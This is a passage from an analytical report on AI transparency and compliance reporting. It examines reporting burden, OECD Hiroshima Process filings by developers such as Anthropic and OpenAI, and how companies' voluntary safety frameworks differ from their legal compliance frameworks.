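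| Links | Lead to a full and current answer | Appear on all subjects, most often where answers take longest to write; some are stale or too general | Lead to real answers on harmless subjects and to general pages on awkward ones |
| Specificity | Holds steady or rises as regimes settle on the same requirements | Falls across the board as reports accumulate, including for harmless facts | Stays high for harmless facts and is low for poor test results, thresholds and promises to stop, even when there is only one report |
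| Which labs disclose least | Those that few regimes cover, or that have only recently begun to report | Those with the fewest safety and policy staff for the number of reports they owe | Those with the weakest results or the most to lose from rivals and lawsuits, including well-staffed ones |
| Effect of a shared template | Reports become easier to compare and keep their substance | Detail returns, because staff have more time for each answer | Companies save time but disclose no more, unless the template requires specific facts and someone checks them |

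## How reporting fatigue would work and how heavy the burden is

If several reports need the same few experts' time, each answer gets less attention unless the company adds staff or reuses what it has already written. Most of the experimental evidence for this mechanism comes from surveys of ordinary people.

### Satisficing in surveys

Survey researchers use "satisficing" to mean giving an acceptable answer instead of the best one. Someone asked how often they saw a doctor last year could count the visits month by month, or could just say "three or four times". Jon Krosnick brought the term into survey research in 1991. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) lists the three causes he gave: a difficult task, a respondent who lacks the ability to do it well, and low motivation. A long questionnaire could plausibly make the task harder and reduce motivation.

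*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) tested this with a web survey in Croatia. The researchers told some people the survey would take 10 minutes, others 20 and others 30, and put the blocks of questions in random order. The same question therefore came early for some people and late for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of its subject.

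Of the people who expected a 10-minute survey, 75 percent started it, compared with 65 percent of those who expected 20 minutes and 62 percent of those who expected 30. People also answered later questions faster and more briefly, and rated lists of items more uniformly.

Other studies disagree about how much length matters. Hanson and colleagues cite a web survey in which 31 percent of people answered a version with 91 items and 19 percent answered one with 359. They also cite a review of 25 paper surveys, only six of which had significantly lower response rates for the longer form. In their own 2021 experiment in Austria, slightly more people answered a 35-minute questionnaire than a 50-minute one, but the quality of the answers was about the same.

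One experiment they describe is closer to the situation of a company under several regimes. Researchers split a 30-minute questionnaire into two 15-minute parts and asked people to complete them separately. The single long version had the higher response rate. A second request apparently put people off more than a longer questionnaire did, so five short reports could be more of a nuisance than one long report with the same questions.

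### From one respondent to a company

A company doesn't tire the way a person does halfway through a web survey. Several employees write its report over days or weeks, in any order, and lawyers and policy staff check the draft. The company can hire more people or keep a file of approved answers. The report carries the company's name, and under the state laws the company risks a fine if it fails to report.

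Krosnick's three causes, task difficulty, ability and motivation, carry over to disclosure reports better than the effect of a question's position does. The task is hard when a question is unclear or when several departments each know part of the answer. Ability depends on whether the person writing the report can reach the person who ran the test. Motivation depends partly on whether anyone seems likely to read the report.

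Legal review could worsen the effects of reporting fatigue, because a lawyer may approve a general sentence in minutes but send a specific one back with questions. A busy writer would soon learn to start with the general sentence. Shortage of time and fear of liability would then lead to the same vague answer, and a reader could not tell which had caused it.

Fatigue is also hard to detect in the reports themselves. The first Hiroshima questionnaire had seven sections in a fixed order, from the identification of risks to benefits to humanity. If companies wrote less in the last section, they might have been tired of the form or had less to say about the subject. To repeat Galesic and Bosnjak's test, the OECD would have had to shuffle the sections for each company.

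### How far 1,000 hours would go

The following numbers are invented. A company has 1,000 staff hours a year for reporting and must answer 40 questions under each of five regimes. Twenty-four of the questions are the same in all five regimes, and the other 16 are unique to each regime.

If separate teams answer every form from scratch, they write 5 × 40 = 200 answers and have five hours for each. If the company writes the common part once, it needs 24 + (5 × 16) = 104 distinct answers and has about 9.6 hours for each. The table also shows the effect of adding a sixth, similar regime.

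| | Distinct answers | Hours per answer, if the company spends 1,000 hours | Total hours, if each answer gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five regimes, answered separately | 200 | 5.0 | 1,000 |
| Five regimes, common part written once | 104 | 9.6 | 520 |
| Six regimes, answered separately | 240 | 4.2 | 1,200 |
| Six regimes, common part written once | 120 | 8.3 | 600 |

Reusing answers under five regimes frees 480 hours. The company can use those hours to nearly double the time it spends on each answer, or it can keep the answers as they were and cut its reporting budget by almost half. The same paragraph would appear in five places in both cases.

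An extra hour spent on a common answer improves five reports, which gives a company some reason to put its best work there, but a mistake in that answer also appears in all five. Adapting each common answer to the other four regimes, at an hour per regime, uses 96 of the hours the company saved and still leaves about 8.7 hours for each answer.

The saving depends on how many questions call for the same facts. If only 8 of the 40 did, the company would have to write 168 answers, with just under six hours for each, which is hardly better than writing every answer from scratch.

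Even if the company reuses every answer it can, a fixed budget leaves less time for each answer as regimes accumulate. With one regime, the company could have spent 25 hours on each answer. Fatigue therefore depends on whether the reporting budget grows more slowly than the number of distinct answers. Companies do not publish their reporting budgets, so outsiders rely on official estimates and on what reporting staff tell interviewers.

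### Estimates in hours and dollars

The official estimates range from an afternoon to a couple of months of one person's time. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the Hiroshima questionnaire takes about three to four hours, as did the instructions for the original version. That version had 39 questions, which leaves five or six minutes for each. An employee could paste in existing text at that speed, but could hardly collect new facts from several departments. Microsoft's first report was 60 pages long, which allows four minutes a page at the upper estimate. The OECD adds that the time depends on internal coordination and on whether the information is available, and these probably account for most of the work.

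A proposed American rule came with a much higher figure. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that develop the most capable models or own large computing clusters. According to the Federal Register (2024), these companies would have reported their plans for the next six months. Developers would also have reported how they protect their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

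After its first full account, a company would have had to report only changes. That would have reduced the burden, but the bureau would have added some of it back by requiring a company that no longer met the reporting criteria to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, from at most 15 respondents. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours by 15 and gets 333 per company, or about eight working weeks for one person. If only five companies had qualified, the same total would have been 1,000 hours each.

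Several trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the bureau's estimate far too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which mainly shows how little anyone knew. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a tracker of AI laws, lists the rule as never finalised, so nobody could check the estimate against real filings.

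Official estimates of paperwork burden are generally unreliable. Federal auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

When California's economists estimated the cost of new privacy rules in 2024, they assumed that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours and that the work in each later year would take 15 to 30 percent of that. These percentages are a forecast, and the assessments concern personal data, not frontier models. Still, a company that updates last year's report should need much less time than one writing its first, so an estimate of first-year costs will overstate the burden of a settled regime.

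None of these sums is large for a leading developer. The highest figure Rinehart quotes for the American rule is $815,500 a year, from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Five regimes at that price would cost about $4.1 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which the heavier state duties apply, and the largest labs earn far more than that.

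Expert time is harder to buy. Five regimes at 333 hours each would take 1,665 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. If a team of five testing specialists did all of it, each would lose about eight weeks of work. Lawyers and policy staff would do much of the writing, so the specialists would lose less time, but they might lose it just before a release.

### What reporting staff told interviewers

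For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, the Japan-based researchers Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, about the work of filling in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire. Anthropic did not take part. In most cases the researchers spoke to the person who had drafted the answers, for 30 to 45 minutes.

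Several interviewees called the questionnaire repetitive, too long and hard to complete. Many were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. They did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company, and firms that both build and use AI did not know which role to write about. Some asked for a word or page limit because other companies' long reports were hard to read.

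Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data and write new documents. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to their own departments and coordinate them. The work that one more regime adds therefore depends on how much a company already publishes. Frontier developers with system cards and safety frameworks probably found the exercise easier, although the researchers do not report results by company.

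Interviewees complained about repetition within a single questionnaire, which better editing could have removed without any agreement between governments. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records that companies had already asked for fewer repetitive questions during the 2024 trial, so the complaint persisted after a round of revision. When overlap between regimes came up, it was mainly because some interviewees hoped the Hiroshima report would fit national laws well enough to reduce their other reporting.

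These people also came from companies that had finished the form, so any company that found it too much trouble would not have been on the list.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, written for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) tried to reach such companies. They collected 110 survey responses, held interviews, and read the 24 reports then available. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. Since only 24 organisations had filed, most respondents had probably never filled in the HAIP questionnaire. The survey is therefore better evidence of how well people knew the questionnaire (about half knew of it, but not in detail) than of how long it took to complete.

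The researchers' findings on burden mostly concern small firms. A small company may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete the questionnaire, and its clients or suppliers may hold the information it needs. Many smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing but said little about governance, which the researchers think may reflect limited resources and less developed procedures. The open format also added work, because companies had to decide what to include before writing.

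Large developers do not fit this pattern. Bogen and colleagues found that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and that they preferred to direct readers to documents they managed themselves. A general shortage of staff does not easily explain this. The incentive view fits better, although a company that has already written a long system card may honestly see no point in repeating it.

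Preparing the reports also helped the companies. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants say the exercise was unexpectedly useful for clarifying who was responsible for what and improving communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many interviewees told Ema and colleagues the same. Their later summary, the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, says some companies found the preparation as valuable as the published report.

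Participants had some reason to be polite about the scheme because its organisers would read their comments, and nobody measured the benefits. The benefits would probably shrink with repetition in any case. A developer may discover from its first questionnaire that no one is responsible for a certain risk, but it is unlikely to make the same discovery from its fifth that year.

Motivation may have been a bigger problem than length. Several interviewees told Ema and colleagues that neither their coworkers nor outsiders understood what the Hiroshima report was for. One thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong incentive. If Krosnick's account applies to companies, they will give poor answers to even a short form when nobody seems to read it.

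### Who filed again

The Hiroshima report is voluntary, so it would be the easiest one for a company with too many reports to write to drop. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year. Most of the first reports came out in spring 2025, and duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 then took effect for many of the same developers. If legal reporting were crowding out voluntary reporting, some of those developers should have disappeared from the Hiroshima register.

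In late November 2026 the OECD register contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Fifteen organisations appear by name in both years. In the register's text, one row in each year also lists the United States as the country but gives no company name. The 2025 row is Google's, because the list of first-round reports compiled by Bogen and colleagues includes Google and otherwise matches the register up to that November. The 2026 row is almost certainly Google's too. Counting Google, 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, or 64 percent, filed again.

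The other nine were these:

| Organisation | Size | Pages in first report | First report published | Pledged in May 2026 to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Lake | Micro | 13 | March 2025 | No |
| AI21 | Large | 12 | March 2025 | No |
| Preferred Networks | Large | 13 | April 2025 | Yes |
| KYP.ai | Medium | 27 | April 2025 | Yes |
| SoftBank | Large | 15 | April 2025 | Yes |
| TELUS Digital | Large | 43 | May 2025 | No |
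| Milestone | Large | 18 | October 2025 | No |
| Amazon | Large | 23 | October 2025 | Yes |
| ABEJA | Medium | 10 | November 2025 | Yes |

Some of these organisations may not have dropped out. Amazon, Milestone and ABEJA published their first reports in October and November 2025, so on a yearly cycle they were only a few weeks late. TELUS Digital had marked several sections of its first report as not applicable, and its parent company did file again. Excluding those four, 16 of 21 organisations returned. The OECD also published 31 of the 35 reports from 2026 on 2 October, so a company could have filed in November and still be waiting for its report to be published.

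An organisation's size does not explain much about whether it filed again. Of the 18 large organisations in Bogen and colleagues' list, 12 filed again, as did three of the six smaller ones. One more repeat filing by a small organisation would have made the two rates equal. The longest reports did not put companies off either. The median first report was 18 pages among those that filed again and 15 among those that did not, and Microsoft filed again after writing 60 pages.

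Follow-through on the pledges looks worse at first sight. When the OECD (2026) launched a simplified version of the questionnaire in May, it listed 56 organisations that had promised to complete it (counting Google, whose name is again missing from the text). Six months later, 21 had a report in the register and 35 did not, including Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral.

Experience with the form seems to have helped. Of the 16 pledgers that had filed in the first round, 11 filed again, compared with 10 of the 40 newcomers. If earlier reports had worn companies out, the first-round filers should have filed at a lower rate than the newcomers. They may have been more committed, or they may have found it easier to update an old report than to write a new one. Many of the newcomers were small French firms that signed up around a launch event in Paris, and some may have lost interest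 before starting the form.

The OECD accepts reports at any time, so a missing report does not yet mean that a company has broken its promise. The date of 1 September 2026 was only the cut-off for inclusion in the OECD's next review. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor the application of the G7 Hiroshima AI* names 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 to take part. All of them eventually did, but Amazon's report appeared more than six months after the April deadline.

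Of the frontier developers that filed in the first round, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed again, Google almost certainly has, and Amazon still may. Anthropic filed again even though it was not on the list of pledges, and Cohere filed for the first time. The new legal duties have therefore not driven the leading labs out of the voluntary scheme, although a company that files again could put less work into its second report.

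Meta and Mistral are better examples of absence, because both helped develop the original questionnaire but neither has a report in the register for either year. Fatigue from writing Hiroshima reports cannot explain this, though the companies may have been busy with other regimes or seen little to gain from this one.

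## Direct answers, links and repeated text in the Hiroshima reports

In one week of April 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each published answers to the same 39 questions from the OECD. No other regime has had so many developers answer identical questions in public, so the Hiroshima reports are the best place to look for copied text and answers that point to other documents. They are a weaker test of reporting fatigue, because the four companies filed before their EU and Californian duties began, when they had fewer reports to write than now.

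### Thirty-nine questions

The OECD's questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections of two to eight questions. The blank form has an empty box after almost every question. Only one is a yes-or-no question, on whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks. For the others, each company decided how much to write and whether to cover one model or the whole organisation.

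Some of the questions overlap. Two consecutive questions concern whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and three in different sections concern international technical standards. One question is about labelling AI-generated content, and another in the next section is about research on such labels. A company that answered all of these in full would have to repeat itself, so the form causes some of the repetition in the reports.

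According to the OECD's instructions, its staff would check that a company came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but would not assess the substance of the answers. An answer that was only a working link would therefore pass. The OECD now promises even less, with a disclaimer on its register that reports are published without any review or verification of their content.

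### Two readings of the first round

The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read ranged from 9 to 60 pages. About a third linked extensively to outside pages, and about a third referred back to earlier answers in the same report. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with accounts of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Someone comparing two companies' red-teaming might therefore find a general policy in one report and the tests of a single product in the other.

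Most of the answers were general. Companies described their safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most companies did not distinguish measures already in use from those they were planning or testing, so a reader could credit a company with a safeguard that did not yet exist. Telecoms companies explained how AI fitted into their ordinary risk management but wrote little about the dangers of frontier models.

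Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies could answer that they did. On privacy, for example, companies tended to report that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data.

Some companies added links to a full answer, some gave links instead of an answer, and some hardly used them. Larger firms, which had more published material to link to, generally relied on links more.

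The page counts only loosely support the researchers' suggestion that heavily scrutinised companies give less detail than they could. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, Amazon's at 23, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Anthropic was much smaller than Microsoft, so the gap between those two could reflect a shortage of staff, but West Lake, with fewer than ten employees, wrote 13 pages. The companies evidently had very different ideas of what the report was for.

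Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. These ties do not seem to have softened the study much, since its least flattering finding is about the largest developers.

The OECD's own analysis is more positive. In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examined 20 of the reports. The OECD (2025) said in its press release that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate risks. An OECD summary describes "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency".

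One round of reports is weak evidence for either trend. There were no earlier Hiroshima reports to compare them with, so any evidence that methods were improving had to come from the companies' own accounts. The 20 organisations volunteered, so they are a poor guide to the culture of developers in general. The OECD runs the scheme and wants more companies to join, so it has a reason to stress the good news.

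The two analyses seem to disagree most about large companies. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD found that bigger companies generally had better-developed methods for judging systemic risks and dangers to society as a whole. Smaller firms focused on narrower risks and informed their clients directly, through contracts. Both analyses could be right, since a company can have good procedures and write little about them. However, the OECD relied on the companies' unverified descriptions of those procedures.

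Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the form was unstructured. Companies also emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This is some evidence for convergence, because the G7 code they were reporting on did not require them to follow EU law.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI filled in the form

Anthropic and OpenAI each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on the same evening. Anthropic's report is mostly links, while OpenAI's is mostly prose.

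The table sorts their answers into three groups. A direct answer gives enough information to stand alone, even if it also includes links. A pointer only sends the reader elsewhere, and a mixed answer contains a pointer and some information. Anthropic's pointers lead to its website, while OpenAI's lead to other answers in the same report.

| Section | Questions | Anthropic: direct | Anthropic: mixed | Anthropic: pointer | OpenAI: direct | OpenAI: mixed | OpenAI: pointer |
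|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying risks | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Managing risks and security | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Transparency | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Labelling AI content | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Safety research | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7. Benefits to humanity | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
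| Total | 39 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 32 | 3 | 4 |

Almost all of the links in Anthropic's Hiroshima report lead to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages that groups the company's practices by theme, such as security or societal impact, and tags each practice with the pledges it relates to. In Anthropic's PDF copy of the Hub, the description of the Responsible Scaling Policy has tags for the Hiroshima code, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge. Anthropic had therefore written one account for several regimes before it filled in the Hiroshima form, and it used the form to direct readers to that account.

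Ten of the index's 39 answers form five pairs with identical wording. Anthropic gave the same sentence in answer to two OECD questions, one about its research to reduce AI's social and environmental risks and one about its research to increase the benefits. It cited the Hub's section on internal and external risk assessments in six answers.

Some of the references are a poor match for the questions. The longest question in the form has five parts on security, including how the company protects its model weights and how often it reviews its security measures. Anthropic replied to all five with one sentence naming two parts of the Hub. When asked whether it prioritises projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, it referred to a section on public benefit research and said the section highlights Constitutional AI, its method of training models on written principles. That method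 has no obvious connection with those goals.

The three direct answers are a "yes" on incident reports, a description of staff training, and an explanation of how Anthropic tells users they are dealing with an AI. The mixed answers add a few facts, such as Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and its information-sharing agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

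Anthropic used links instead of written answers for harmless subjects, such as its educational programmes, as well as for its safety tests. This suggests that it had decided to keep its account in one place and was not mainly trying to avoid awkward subjects. An overworked team might have made that decision, but so might a team that had just finished the Hub and saw no point in copying it out, so the links cannot show that Anthropic was tired of reporting. Whatever the reason, someone who reads only the Hiroshima report will learn almost nothing about how Anthropic tests a model.

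OpenAI wrote much more and repeated itself in a different way. Its answer on identifying risks includes a passage of about 55 words on how the company aligns a model to human preferences, red-teams it and adds safeguards such as monitoring. OpenAI uses the same passage, with small changes in hyphenation, in its answer on data quality and bias in training data. The passage doesn't fit there because it mostly concerns work done after the first stage of training. OpenAI then answers the question by describing how it filters explicit images and personal information out of its data.

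Other facts recur in different wording. OpenAI describes its work with the child-safety organisation Thorn in two sections, and mentions its educational programme, OpenAI Academy, in three of the four answers in the last section. This repetition probably reflects overlapping questions more than careless copying.

One of OpenAI's cross-references is probably a mistake. When the OECD asked whether the company takes part in research collaborations on AI safety and risk evaluation, OpenAI referred to its answer about watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. That cross-reference made sense for the previous question, where OpenAI had also used it. The relevant information is two answers further up, where OpenAI describes research grants and partnerships with academic labs. The company had nothing to gain by hiding those, so haste explains the error better than strategy does.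 This is the clearest sign of inattention in either report, but it is only one mistake in 39 answers.

OpenAI's direct answers are not always specific. The company states that a High capability score triggers safeguards before deployment and a Critical score triggers them before further development, but not what a model must be able to do to receive either score. Nobody could check its claim that its security reviews are continuous, unlike its report of an independent audit at least once a year. It also reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined GPT-4o, but no answer gives the result of a safety test.

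The most detailed figures are about charitable projects. OpenAI's longest answer, to the last question in the form, describes projects in medicine, farming and education, including ten schools testing a learning app in Kenya. This makes it unlikely that its staff had run out of energy by the end of the form. The contrast with the answers on testing fits the incentive view better, since companies like to publicise charitable projects. But the OECD had asked for examples of such projects, while its questions on testing were mainly about methods. OpenAI also listed 12 system cards and addenda, where readers could look for test results.

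OpenAI says it describes the sources of its training data only "at a high level" in its system cards to protect trade secrets. The incentive view predicts this kind of omission, and OpenAI would have the same reason to withhold detail if the questionnaire were shorter.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with a roughly 800-word answer to a question that Anthropic answered in one sentence. Microsoft answered the first seven questions in prose, except for the yes-or-no question, and supplemented its answers with references to other sections and outside documents.

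Microsoft's long first answer repeats a paragraph of about 70 words immediately after itself, an obvious editing error. In it, Microsoft writes that its experience with various frameworks revealed "significant overlap in core expectations", including risk assessment and incident reporting. This is useful support for the convergence view from a company that has to fill in the forms, though Microsoft had an interest in encouraging governments to align them.

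In another slip, Microsoft directs readers to "Section 5D" for its work on the 2024 elections, but section 5 of the questionnaire has only two questions, *a* and *b*. The reference may be left over from an earlier draft.

Microsoft also reused material from its safety framework, which helped the reader. Its answer names the three high-risk capabilities that it tracks: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It also repeats the company's promise to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. Anyone can read that promise in a dated public report, even if Microsoft later rewrites the framework. By contrast, someone looking for Anthropic's thresholds has to go from the Hiroshima report to the Hub and then to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

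Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also begins with the company's own words rather than a link. It is 28 pages long, about the same length as OpenAI's.

### When a link helps and when it loses the record

A good link leads to more detail than the form has room for. When OpenAI described the outside testing of its o1 model, it named the testers, Apollo Research and METR, said what each had tested, and linked to the system card that contains their findings. Readers learn the main facts from the answer itself and know what to expect from the card.

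Links also make updates easier. A developer that changes how often it retests its models has to edit only the page its reports link to, not every report.

But when a company changes a page, it also changes what its old reports link to. When asked about data quality and bias, Anthropic referred readers to part of the Hub for "the latest information". It also wrote in the report that it updates the Hub with each model release. A reader who follows the reference in December 2026 should therefore find information about Anthropic's models at that time, although the answer is dated April 2025. To see what the page contained when Anthropic filed the report, the reader would need an archived copy, which may not exist.

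Anthropic partly avoided this problem in its next answer, on intellectual property. Besides the Hub, it named a section of the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time. A reader can still look for that document after Anthropic has updated the Hub.

The loss matters most to anyone trying to measure whether disclosures are thinning. To tell whether a company has dropped a threshold or a test since last year, a reader needs both years' text. If the company links to the same page each year, its two reports will look identical whether it has removed half of the page or doubled the detail, so it gets no visible credit for improving.

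The OECD's pages can also change. An older OECD copy of the report from Anthropic (2025) has the publication date 22 April 2025, a week later than the date on the current page, although the opening answers are the same.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the form, "even if this involves copying and pasting from existing sources", and explain briefly what each link contains. This advice implies that copied text is often better than a link. Copied text also stays as it was on the day the company filed it. A link to a dated PDF would do nearly as well. Anthropic has put a PDF of the Hub on its web server, so it can clearly provide fixed copies, but its Hiroshima answers refer to the Hub by name without giving a version.

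### The 2026 form

The OECD redesigned the questionnaire before most companies filed again. It launched version 2.0 in May, after organisations from seven countries had tried it out. Microsoft said it worked on the new version through an informal OECD-led task force, IT Brief Australia reported.

The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, most with boxes to tick. These questions have more than 40 lettered parts, several of which call for written answers, so the new version is not obviously shorter. Companies now state whether they build models, build applications or use other firms' systems, and symbols beside each question show who should answer it.

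The OECD has merged some of the overlapping questions, such as those on content labels, and added new ones about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. It has also added questions on testing in different languages and on publishing statistics about how people use AI. Both topics come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of company pledges. A developer can therefore report on several pledges in one place, but the form gets longer with each pledge the OECD adds.

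The redesign makes some facts harder to leave out and others easier.

| Subject | 2025 form | 2026 form | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Open question on how the company defines and classifies risks | Tick list, then a required answer on how it sets thresholds for unreasonable risk | Thresholds are harder to omit, though a company without formal ones can describe its general process |
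| Decision to deploy a model | No question on who decides | Required answer on who decides, on what evidence and with which safeguards | More named duties that readers can check |
| Outside testing | Open question on how the company uses independent experts | Tick box, then yes or no on national AI safety institutes | Comparison is easier, but the testers' names can disappear |
| Public documents | Question on what they contain | Tick list, then links | A link is now what the OECD wants |
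| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Open question | Tick list, with optional details | Comparison is easier, with less explanation |
| Cost of compliance | No question | Optional estimate of staff time and yearly expenses | Companies could publish their first figures |

The counts of direct answers and pointers above apply only to 2025, and extending them to Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 reports would require adjusting for the new form. On that form, ticking the same box as another company is not copying, and supplying a link that the OECD requests is not avoiding the question. If pointers have become rarer since 2025, the tick boxes may be the reason.

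A fairer comparison would use questions whose subject hasn't changed and that still require a written answer. The question on staff training is one. Its subject isn't commercially sensitive, so trade secrets would be an unlikely reason for less detailed answers. The new question on thresholds is a better test of whether the 2025 form led companies to give only links. A company that gave only a link then but states its thresholds now probably needed a clearer question. One that still gives only a link probably prefers to publish the information elsewhere, since the OECD has now asked for it directly.

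The OECD has started to publish its own analysis of the new reports, first in *Inside AI risk management* and then in *Governing agentic AI*. The answers to the optional question on cost may be the most useful for studying reporting fatigue. If each company gave even a rough estimate of its staff hours every year, researchers could see whether reporting budgets are keeping up with the number of reports.

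## One compliance document for several legal regimes

A company risks little by giving a vague answer on the Hiroshima form, but under California's SB 53 the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by keeping their original framework as a voluntary policy and writing a second document for regulators.

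Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, about two weeks before the Californian duties began. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to reflect its own view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

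### How one text serves California and the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the complete safety framework that California law requires the company to publish. In the EU, it is only a public summary. OpenAI has a separate Safety and Security Framework under the code of practice, whose signatories send the full text of their frameworks to the AI Office.

One text can serve both regimes because neither requires much public detail. For example, OpenAI says that it sets certain test scores in advance and that a model reaching them may have moved into a higher risk tier, but it doesn't give the scores. If they are in the full European text, the AI Office can compare them with the results in OpenAI's model report. Californian officials and the public can't make this comparison from the summary or tell whether the full text contains the scores.

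California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to the framework it published in the state, but probably could not enforce a promise that appears only in the European text.

### The paired documents compared

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with related documents such as these two. The study and the companies' own texts show how each pair differs.

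| | Anthropic: voluntary policy | Anthropic: compliance framework | OpenAI: voluntary framework | OpenAI: compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
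| Thresholds | Four, with numerical tests for automated research | Tiers for all four risks | High and Critical levels, each with a point by which safeguards must be ready | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none |
| Outside scrutiny | Review of its Risk Reports | Independent review of security controls | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Outside experts "may" give input |
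| Security | Keep or improve current protections | Regular tests of controls, including attempted break-ins | Examples of possible controls | Named controls, such as encryption |
| Revision | Marked-up copies of most revisions | Changelog with reasons within 30 days | Changelog | Changelog with reasons within 30 days |

Anthropic's voluntary policy covers fewer risks than its compliance framework. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons. It also uses "catastrophic risk" for much greater harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage could meet California's definition of a catastrophe but fall far short of the policy's.

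The policy is more precise about automated research. Its threshold applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. At that point Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company and to have at least one outside expert review its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models.

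The compliance framework takes this threshold from the policy, but with a delay. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the policy on 8 July 2026 and changed the matching compliance tier on 24 July. For 16 days the company had two definitions of the same danger, and the enforceable document contained the outdated one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its compliance framework use the same threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at its High and Critical levels, but the compliance framework does not assign safeguards to its tiers. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model unless it has reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It decides what is acceptable by weighing all the evidence, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken this promise.

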